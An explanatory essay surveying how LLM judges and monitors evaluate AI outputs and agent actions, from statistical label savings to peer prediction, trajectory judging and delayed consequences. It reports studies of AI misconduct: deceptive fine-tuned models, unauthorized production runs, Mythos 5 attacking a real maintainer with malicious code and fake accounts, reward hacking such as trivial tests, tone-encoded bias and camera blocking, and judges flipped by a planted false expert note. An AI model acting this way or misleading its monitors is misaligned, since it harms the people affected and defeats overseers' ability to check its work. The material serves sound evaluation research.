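To measure the savings in practice, Dorner and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the judge's own answers as the key. The multiplier stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly, ranked the ten leading models of July 2024 badly out of order. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's preferences between chatbots replaced those of human experts, the multiplier came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. All these models are now old. The theorem doesn't depend on them, but the measured savings could differ for current judges.

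Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges ranked two somewhat newer models in the wrong order. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw scores from two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, it was 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. The judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. Fiedler measured this with the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses. It was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

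A refined form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times the true difference. An unbiased method can still be far off on a particular set of labels. A cheaper correction, which estimated the judge's error rates once and reused them for both models, put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, which was worse than no correction. Reusing old labels is therefore risky, and a developer with a new model may have to pay for new labels.

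### What escapes the limit

The theorem does not apply when answers are sufficiently easier to judge than to produce, as with formal proofs. If the judge makes e times as many mistakes as the policy, where e is less than 1, the multiplier can be as high as 2/e. A judge with a tenth of the policy's mistakes could in principle make each label worth 20, though the real gain may be much smaller. For example, if the policy is right 90% of the time and the judge is wrong on 1% of the policy's answers, always by rejecting right ones, the multiplier is about 9.9.

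Such a judge need not be a frontier model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that most of the cheap judges it tested were not measurably worse than frontier models at deciding whether a natural-language proof passed. A model can also be trained specifically to judge. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *FairJudge* that their specialized judge matched or beat larger general-purpose models on judging tasks. But a specialized judge escapes the limit only if it makes fewer mistakes than the policy, and outperforming other judges doesn't establish that.

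Developers can also stop requiring the estimate to be unbiased. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the expert labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the policy's most likely failure rate within those ranges. This can introduce a small bias but makes the estimates steadier. Compared with rival methods, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The larger reduction is roughly what 40% more labels would achieve, which is useful, but the method still needs experts.

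Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but more distinctive ones slightly improved accuracy.

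### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction takes a different approach and never asks a judge whether an answer is right. Economists developed it to elicit honest reports when nobody can check them, for example in reviews and surveys. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. At least two models, the participants, answer the same question. A third and possibly much weaker model, which they call the expert, tries to predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read, called the source, earns

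log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where the target is the participant whose answer the expert is predicting. If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 60%, the source earns log 3, or about 1.1. If it misleads the expert and the probability falls to 5%, the source loses about 1.4. The participants take turns in both roles. Before predicting with the source's help, the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how one relates to the other. Before predicting without help, it sees three earlier questions with only the target's answers.

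The idea is that the expert can learn something about the question from an honest, informative answer, and therefore about what other people or models will say. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the answer of someone who does.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the policy's size, yet the policy recovered most of the lost accuracy. It recovered less when the reward came from an ordinary judge, even one with seven billion parameters. The same training had little effect on models that had not been fine-tuned to deceive, so the training seems to have restored answers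 the policy could already give and added little new ability.

They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The trend also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through standard training on human feedback. Their explanation is that a weak expert relies more on the source than a capable one, which can work out much of the answer alone, so a deceptive source harms the weak expert's prediction more and loses more points.

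The trend is uneven, however. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert, 44.3% with a three-billion-parameter expert, which is below chance, and 74.1% with Qwen2.5-7B itself as the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. In practice, the method therefore needs some true labels, though they can come from easier tasks.

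Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. Across several participant models, the best expert's peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.195 with whether individual answers were correct, while an ordinary seven-billion-parameter judge reached 0.238. If a developer used the peer-prediction scores in place of a judge's verdicts in prediction-powered inference, r² would be about 0.04, and 1,000 expert labels would give about the same precision as 1,040 expert labels alone. Over whole subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

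### What peer prediction assumes

In theory, honesty is an equilibrium under this method, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The basic proof assumes that all the models share prior beliefs about how likely different answers are and how they relate to one another. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ if there are many participants and experts, all from the same population. Both results concern models that try to maximize their scores, through training or by reasoning about the scoring. For ordinary models that do neither, the only support for the method is experimental.

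Neither theorem rules out collusion. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a known weakness of peer prediction. Truth-telling is only one of many equilibria, and uninformative ones can reward participants at least as well. Qiu and colleagues prove that in their version no other equilibrium earns a higher reward than honesty, but another can earn the same reward. For example, if every participant swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in its reports and the expert learned to expect this, the answers would predict each other just as well as honest ones.

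The experiments show that collusion can be a problem. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Even without collusion, the theorems only show that a model has a reason to report what it believes, and several models may share a mistaken belief. If they all expect nurses to cope with the hospital's merged drug tables, their honest reports will predict one another well and earn high scores, but patients could still receive the wrong drug.

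## Judging what an agent did: missing evidence and misread actions

Once an agent has merged the hospital's drug tables, a judge can examine what it did instead of forecasting what it will do. Researchers call the record of the agent's work a trajectory. It starts with the hospital's request, any standing rules about the database and a list of the tools the agent may use. Next are the agent's tool calls, such as commands to copy rows, and the results they returned. The record usually ends with a report to the user, perhaps that the merge is complete. It doesn't include the changed database itself, which may not match the report.

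Judges rarely see all of this. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that general-purpose judges see the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a marking scheme or reference answer. Standard judge templates have no place for the standing rules or the tools the agent called. Some records are also too long to read in full. The transcripts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that carry out research, can exceed four million characters. A judge that has to assess each step as it happens has even less evidence. In *Counsel* (2026), it sees what the agent saw at that step and what the agent did next, but nothing later.

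A judge may need the rest of the record even when the final answer is known to be correct. An agent might answer a question about a patient correctly by opening a file it had no permission to read. *GroundEval* (2026) calls such answers "state-invalid correct". To catch one, a judge needs the access rules and the agent's searches as well as the answer.

### Three sources of a wrong verdict

Suppose the merge skipped 14 rows because some drugs had the same name, and the agent reported success. A judge could wrongly pass the job because the line about skipped rows was missing from its copy of the log. It could see the line but mistake the rows for harmless duplicates, when they were different strengths of the same drugs. Or it could understand that 14 products were now missing from the ordering software and pass the job anyway because more than 99% of the rows had moved.

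Only the misreading is clearly a capability problem. A judge with more knowledge of drugs would be more likely to recognize that the rows weren't duplicates. But a more capable judge still couldn't read a line it never received, and a judge that rates 14 missing products as acceptable needs a different standard. Capability can still help indirectly in both of these cases, since a stronger judge may notice that the log stops abruptly and request the rest, or may apply a written standard more consistently.

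To find out which mistake a judge made, researchers have to change one thing at a time. The experiments with strict and lenient rules varied the standard while keeping the records the same, and Kumar and colleagues varied the evidence.

### When the judge can't see the source

They gave judges the same outputs with and without the material the outputs were supposed to be consistent with, such as a news article or retrieved passages. In one case, a user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that the three passages it had looked at didn't contain enough information. The judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it had only this answer. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

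The researchers also tested judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did not make up for the missing document, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

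A large gap is unsurprising, since the question was whether the document supported the claim. The judges' general knowledge helped very little, which is the more useful finding. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to show that a much stronger one would do no better.

Missing evidence could make judges too harsh as well as too lenient. A judge checking news summaries flagged 80% of the correct sentences as wrong when it didn't have the article, and 31% when it did. Adding a human-written reference summary to the article raised that rate to 70%, probably because the judge treated correct details as errors if the reference left them out. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

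In a test on 166 answers, the judge was given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

These tests mostly used answers and summaries, and the important line in an agent's record may look nothing like the claim it refutes. A search for text similar to "all rows were copied" could easily miss a log entry about a duplicate key. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a language model had to approve a customer-service agent's changes to a shop's database, but the software cut each message to its first 800 characters. In one episode, an order's status appeared at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. A stronger model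 given the same 800 characters couldn't have confirmed it either.

Screenshots can also hide mistakes. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, which looks almost right on the screen. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a language-model judge and a checking program graded the same 120 computer tasks. The judge agreed with human verdicts on 95 tasks, and the program, which read the application's data directly, agreed on 113.

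Feedback from a judge that lacks the right evidence can make another model's work worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers to prompts with requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. In one test, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if they were in a system prompt that the judge never received. Its feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 percentage points. When the researchers told the models to revise without any feedback, the share rose by 5.9 points.

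### More rules, worse verdicts

Im's study mainly measured how closely different ways of evaluating agents agree with one another and with human labels. It also tested whether judges do better when they know the rules an agent had to follow. The agents worked in tau2-bench, a benchmark where they serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop under the company's written rules. In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The agent cancels it even though the rules don't allow this, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode.

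Two people labelled 120 episodes, recording separately whether the agent handled the request correctly, followed the rules and made the right decision about changing the database. In a separate test, Im gave three models the full text of each of these episodes, with and without the written rules. The agreement figures below show how often a judge's pass or fail matched the human label for handling the request correctly. Im weighted the episodes so the sample would represent all 2,160 in the study.

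| Judge | Written rules | Agreement on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 0.604 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 0.615 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.617 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.615 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.737 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0.580 | 0 | 40 |

The rules made almost no difference to the two weaker judges, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, became much stricter. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. A judge that passed every episode would have scored 0.568, almost as high as Sol with the rules.

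The judges had both the rules and the full conversations, so missing evidence can't explain these results. The weaker judges still passed at least 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, which looks like misreading. Sol could recognize the forbidden changes but also rejected work that the annotators had approved, possibly because it applied a different standard. The annotators at first agreed on whether the agent had followed the rules in only 65% of episodes. They then decided that an agent complied if the final state was allowed, even if it had made and corrected mistakes along the way. The verdicts alone don't show whether Sol applied a stricter standard by counting those mistakes against the agent or misread the rules.

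The agents in this study ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are much weaker than Sol. Sol's poor result with the rules therefore did not come from judging a more capable model.

Im compared the judges with a simple program that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. Its agreement was 0.766, not significantly better than Sol's without the rules, and it failed only two of the fully correct episodes. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was guaranteed because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key called for none. Someone must also specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, which is much of what a judge has to work out.

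Strong judges can misread agents' work too. In *Lean4Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated descriptions of the workflows that agents follow. On software tasks, its ratings were only weakly related to how well the workflows performed. It often recognized the explicit steps but missed information that passed implicitly between them. Misreading was probably not the only cause, since success on these tasks also depended on what happened when the workflow ran.

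### Noticing a failure and rating its gravity

A judge can notice that an agent did something wrong and still misjudge how serious it was. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested how 16 models judge severity, using 2,904 records of coding agents. The researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions into real coding sessions. Each model rated the severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

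They measured ranking and calibration separately. A rank correlation shows whether a judge puts the worst records at the top, which is enough for someone who wants to review the worst 50. The average error in points matters when every score above some threshold triggers a review. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90 out of 1, and its scores were off by about one point on average.

Some records had large disagreements that these averages don't show. In one, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a company's full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design.

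| Judge | Unauthorized production run | Public website token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 identified the unauthorized run but gave it a 2, partly because the pipeline had finished without errors. GPT-5.5 acknowledged that the token gave little access but still gave that record a 7. Each of these two models gave both records the same score, so no threshold would flag the serious failure without also flagging the trivial one. At a threshold of 8, no judge in the table would have flagged the production run.

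A judge can give a wrong severity score without being mistaken about values. Sonnet 4.6 may have used a different standard, rating the harm that occurred instead of the harm the agent had risked. GPT-5.4 Nano's error was at least partly factual, because it based its score of 8 for the token on a far worse exposure than a public token could cause. Newer and larger models were generally better at both ranking and calibration, which suggests that capability helps here too.

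Averaging scores from models by different developers reduced errors more than asking one model repeatedly, because different models' biases partly cancel. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were the best pair overall, but their average scores on these two records would be 6 and 5, which would barely distinguish the records.

The reference scores also came from language models, which had information about the failure the researchers had inserted. Apollo Research refined this process until the scores matched its staff's view in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed. A judge's error is therefore measured against Apollo's view of severity, and another organization might reasonably rate the same failures differently.

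### Judges that run their own checks

A judge with tools can look for evidence that the record leaves out. You et al. use the name Agent-as-a-Judge for systems that run checks and use the results before giving a verdict. Such a judge might query a database or rerun a test, then decide from the result whether to check something else. After the drug-table merge, it could count the rows in the old and new tables instead of trusting the agent's report. It still couldn't detect harm to patients that appears weeks later.

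*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives examples of failures that are very hard to find, such as code that mixes up units or lets test data leak into training. To catch these, the judge may have to rerun the agent's code and recompute a figure. Because the judge can make things up, it has to support its claims with line numbers, file names and exact values, and an automated checker penalizes vague reports.

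When the judge in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) can't find enough evidence that the agent met a requirement, it must fail the agent on that requirement and list what is missing. The verdict is the same as for a proven failure, but a developer who reads the explanation can tell the two apart.

Tools don't make a judge better at everything. You et al. compared five agentic judges with ordinary reasoning judges on three standard benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for the agentic ones. On RM-Bench, one agentic judge clearly beat the ordinary judges, and the other four scored below them. But these benchmarks mostly ask which of two finished answers is better, so a judge has few chances to benefit from looking for evidence.

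A judge can also gather the right evidence, understand it and still return the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the agents' full records and tools to inspect the results. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as required, but failed the agent because the note said an expert had done so.

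In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then overrode it. The judges gave the note more weight than their own checks, even though it identified no defect. Deferring to an expert can still be sensible, since the expert may have checked something the judge missed. The Claude judges' longer runs were also more likely to end in a reversal, although harder cases may simply take more steps.

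This weakness could matter when a policy benefits from misleading its judge, because the policy could write in its own record that an expert had approved the work. Brown and colleagues found that a note in the middle of the record had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions but still changed some verdicts.

### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

Judging an action correctly is also different from acting on that judgment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm. The model's reasoning included the claim that the people it was targeting were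 simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They started from the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task. When asked, with about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

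Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

The replay shows that a model can know an action is harmful, and say so when asked, without using that knowledge when it acts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew this distinction, between understanding human values and caring about them, in reply to Barnett. In many runs, the model may never have considered whether its actions were harmful. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

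Such a model might still judge another model's actions well. A separate judge is in much the same position as the model that the researchers questioned, which usually gave the right answer when it had enough evidence. This is a reason to have a separate judge approve an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent to restrain itself. However, these results come only from simulated cybersecurity tasks, and a judge in the middle of a long investigation of its own might behave more like the agent.

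Mythos 5's answers were less reliable before the researchers added information. It often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Less capable Anthropic models made invalid inferences like this less often, so a lack of general capability doesn't explain them. All the invalid inferences the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suspect that training to complete tasks biased the model's reasoning.

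A judge that reads an agent's reasoning could accept such a claim as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning would have justified its actions. The monitor would have needed evidence, independent of the agent's account, of whether the target was real. Better values would not have helped, since attacking a simulated target in a security test is usually harmless.

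## Judging actions whose consequences come after the verdict

Even a judge with a complete and honest record of an agent's work can see only what has happened so far. The evaluation window is the period and the evidence available to the judge when it gives its verdict. Some effects lie outside the window because they are hidden. If the hospital's drug-table merge skipped 14 rows and the log doesn't mention it, the judge could still find out by querying the database. Other effects, such as a nurse choosing the wrong drug three weeks later, lie outside the window because they haven't happened yet, so the judge can't find them with a query.

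Better access to evidence helps a judge only with effects that have already happened but are hidden from it. For effects still to come, the judge has to wait, predict them, or judge something other than the outcome. Waiting is the most reliable option, but a training run can't pause for months before each update, and a harmful action may be impossible to undo by then.

### How much a window leaves out

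Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for g times as much, where g is between 0 and 1. If an action produces one unit of value at every step forever, the total is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). The first H steps contribute (1 − gᴴ)/(1 − g), so a window of H steps leaves out a share of

gᴴ

At g = 0.99, stopping after H = 50 steps leaves out about 61% of the value. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 300 steps. At g = 0.9, 50 steps leave out only about 0.5%.

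A constant stream is still easy to judge, because the part outside the window is like the part inside it. The judge can go wrong when an action's later effects differ from its early ones. Suppose an action gains one unit per step for 50 steps and then loses one unit per step forever. At g = 0.99, the gain inside the judge's window is 39.5, but the later losses come to 60.5, so the true value is −21.

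### Simulating the outcome before asking for a verdict

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose extending the window artificially. Their main example is a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see a table of features and prices. In ordinary training from feedback, the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends. That rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can raise the rating by exaggerating.

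In hindsight simulation, the shopper first decides what to buy, if anything. A model of the world then simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. The evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, learns this result before judging which of two interactions was better. The chatbot trains on these preferences.

In theory, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably, provided the world model doesn't read the conversation. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot has no incentive to create them. Liang and colleagues also prove that when an evaluator compares two policies after H steps, it misses at most gᴴ times the largest possible difference between them. This limit shrinks quickly as H grows, but at g = 0.99 and H = 50 it is still about 61% of that difference, so the proof offers little reassurance about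 slow effects.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The chatbots were small open models, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B served as both the user who gave feedback and the world model. In the shopping task, true utility was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,200 would score 0.8. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

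| When the evaluator gave feedback | User's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback left users very satisfied, though most had bought the wrong product. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from another chatbot, Llama 3 8B, trained on either immediate feedback or hindsight. Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the rating for immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the rating for hindsight was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for immediate feedback and 0.43 for hindsight, and the regret rate, based on whether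 buyers chose to return the product, was 64% and 23%. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, but the differences are large.

However, the facts that decided these outcomes, such as whether the television had 8K resolution, already existed when the chatbot spoke, and the product table often contained them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that revealing hidden facts improves feedback, but much weaker evidence about effects that nobody can look up.

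### When the simulator is weaker than the policy

Liang and colleagues tested a simulator stronger than the chatbot and one equal to it, but not a weaker one. A weaker model could probably still simulate the shopping task, which requires little more than reading a table, but predicting what happens after a change to hospital software is much harder.

Consistent mistakes by the simulator would bias what the policy learns, while random ones would mostly slow training down. Suppose a simulator never predicts that staff will confuse similar drug names. Every simulated merge will then end well, and training will favour quick merges over slower, safer alternatives. This can happen without the policy deceiving the simulator, because actions get more reward when the simulator leaves out their harms.

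It is also harder to keep the simulator independent of the policy. To simulate a purchase, the world model only needs the product the shopper bought as input. To simulate a plan, it needs the plan itself, which the policy wrote, so a reassuring description could influence the simulated result. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, a judge would need about 150 accurate simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

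### Research ideas before and after the work

The best direct evidence of how verdicts change once people see results comes from a study of research ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

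| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. A developer who had used the first scores as a reward would still have trained a policy to produce more ideas like the AI's, without good evidence that they were better.

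Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked. Execution also drew their attention to missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, flaws that a careful reader might have found in some of the proposals.

In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but excluding these projects didn't change the conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. The difficulty of judging is less likely to have gone away, since the judges were human experts, whose scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. Si and colleagues suggest training predictors on recorded results, as Wen and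 colleagues did with published research ideas.

### Early measurements that stand in for late outcomes

A judge that can't wait for the final outcome may still be able to use early measurements of what happened. Economists combine such measurements into a surrogate index, a prediction of the final outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school system that wants to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates but so far has only test scores. An experiment shows how smaller classes affect the scores. Records of other students, which needn't include class size, show how scores relate to graduation.

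In the simplest version, researchers multiply the effect on each score by the weight estimated for that score from the records, then add the results. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra mathematics point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point predicts one 0.3 percentage points higher, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

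The method needs a sound experiment, and scores must predict graduation equally well in both sets of students. It also needs surrogacy, which means that class size affects graduation only through the scores, so once a student's scores are known, class size shouldn't help predict whether the student graduates. This condition would fail if smaller classes also taught persistence that the tests don't measure. Researchers couldn't detect this from the data, because neither dataset records both class size and graduation.

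Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicting them with data from three others. Results from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years, and the estimate was more precise than one based on the full nine years of outcomes.

Surrogacy can fail when a policy is rewarded for raising the early measurements. An AI tutor rewarded for the graduation rate predicted from test scores could raise those scores by drilling students on likely test questions. A student who scores 80 after drilling may know less than one who scored 80 without it, and so be less likely to graduate. The index would still predict a gain of 2.6 points even if the tutor had no effect on graduation. Similarly, an agent at the hospital that was rewarded when staff reported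 fewer ordering errors in the first week could lower the count by making the reporting form harder to find.

An index can also mislead when nobody is exploiting it. People with more free time may use a website more both this week and next year, so records can exaggerate how much of a boost in this week's use will carry over to next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding could produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

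Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same at two weeks as at two months 95% of the time.

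The exceptions tend to involve pricing, aggressive efforts to raise revenue, and the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality measures, including those aimed at clickbait, from its ranking system for one group of users. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above a comparison group's after three months.

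The Netflix figure describes changes that its staff chose to test, and two months is still a short period. A policy that searches for anything that raises an early measurement could find the equivalent of clickbait far more often than engineers propose it. Acting on an index doesn't always make it unreliable, though. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue improved on the status quo, while policies that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months made no detectable difference. That risk is greater when a policy can invent new ways to influence the measurements.

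### Judging conduct instead of outcomes

A judge can also ask whether each step is a sensible thing to do, without waiting to see how it turns out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns to choose actions that increase

reward for this step + discounted rewards for all later steps

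Under MONA, it learns to increase

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on the action's actual outcome. The policy can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look worthwhile to the overseer. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a reward that none could earn alone.

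The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for both:

- In a coding task, a model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad code that passed. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
- In a loan task, a model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor didn't notice. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
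- In a grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

Under MONA, the policy gained nothing at the first step from making a later reward easier to earn, so the overseer didn't have to recognize any of these tricks.

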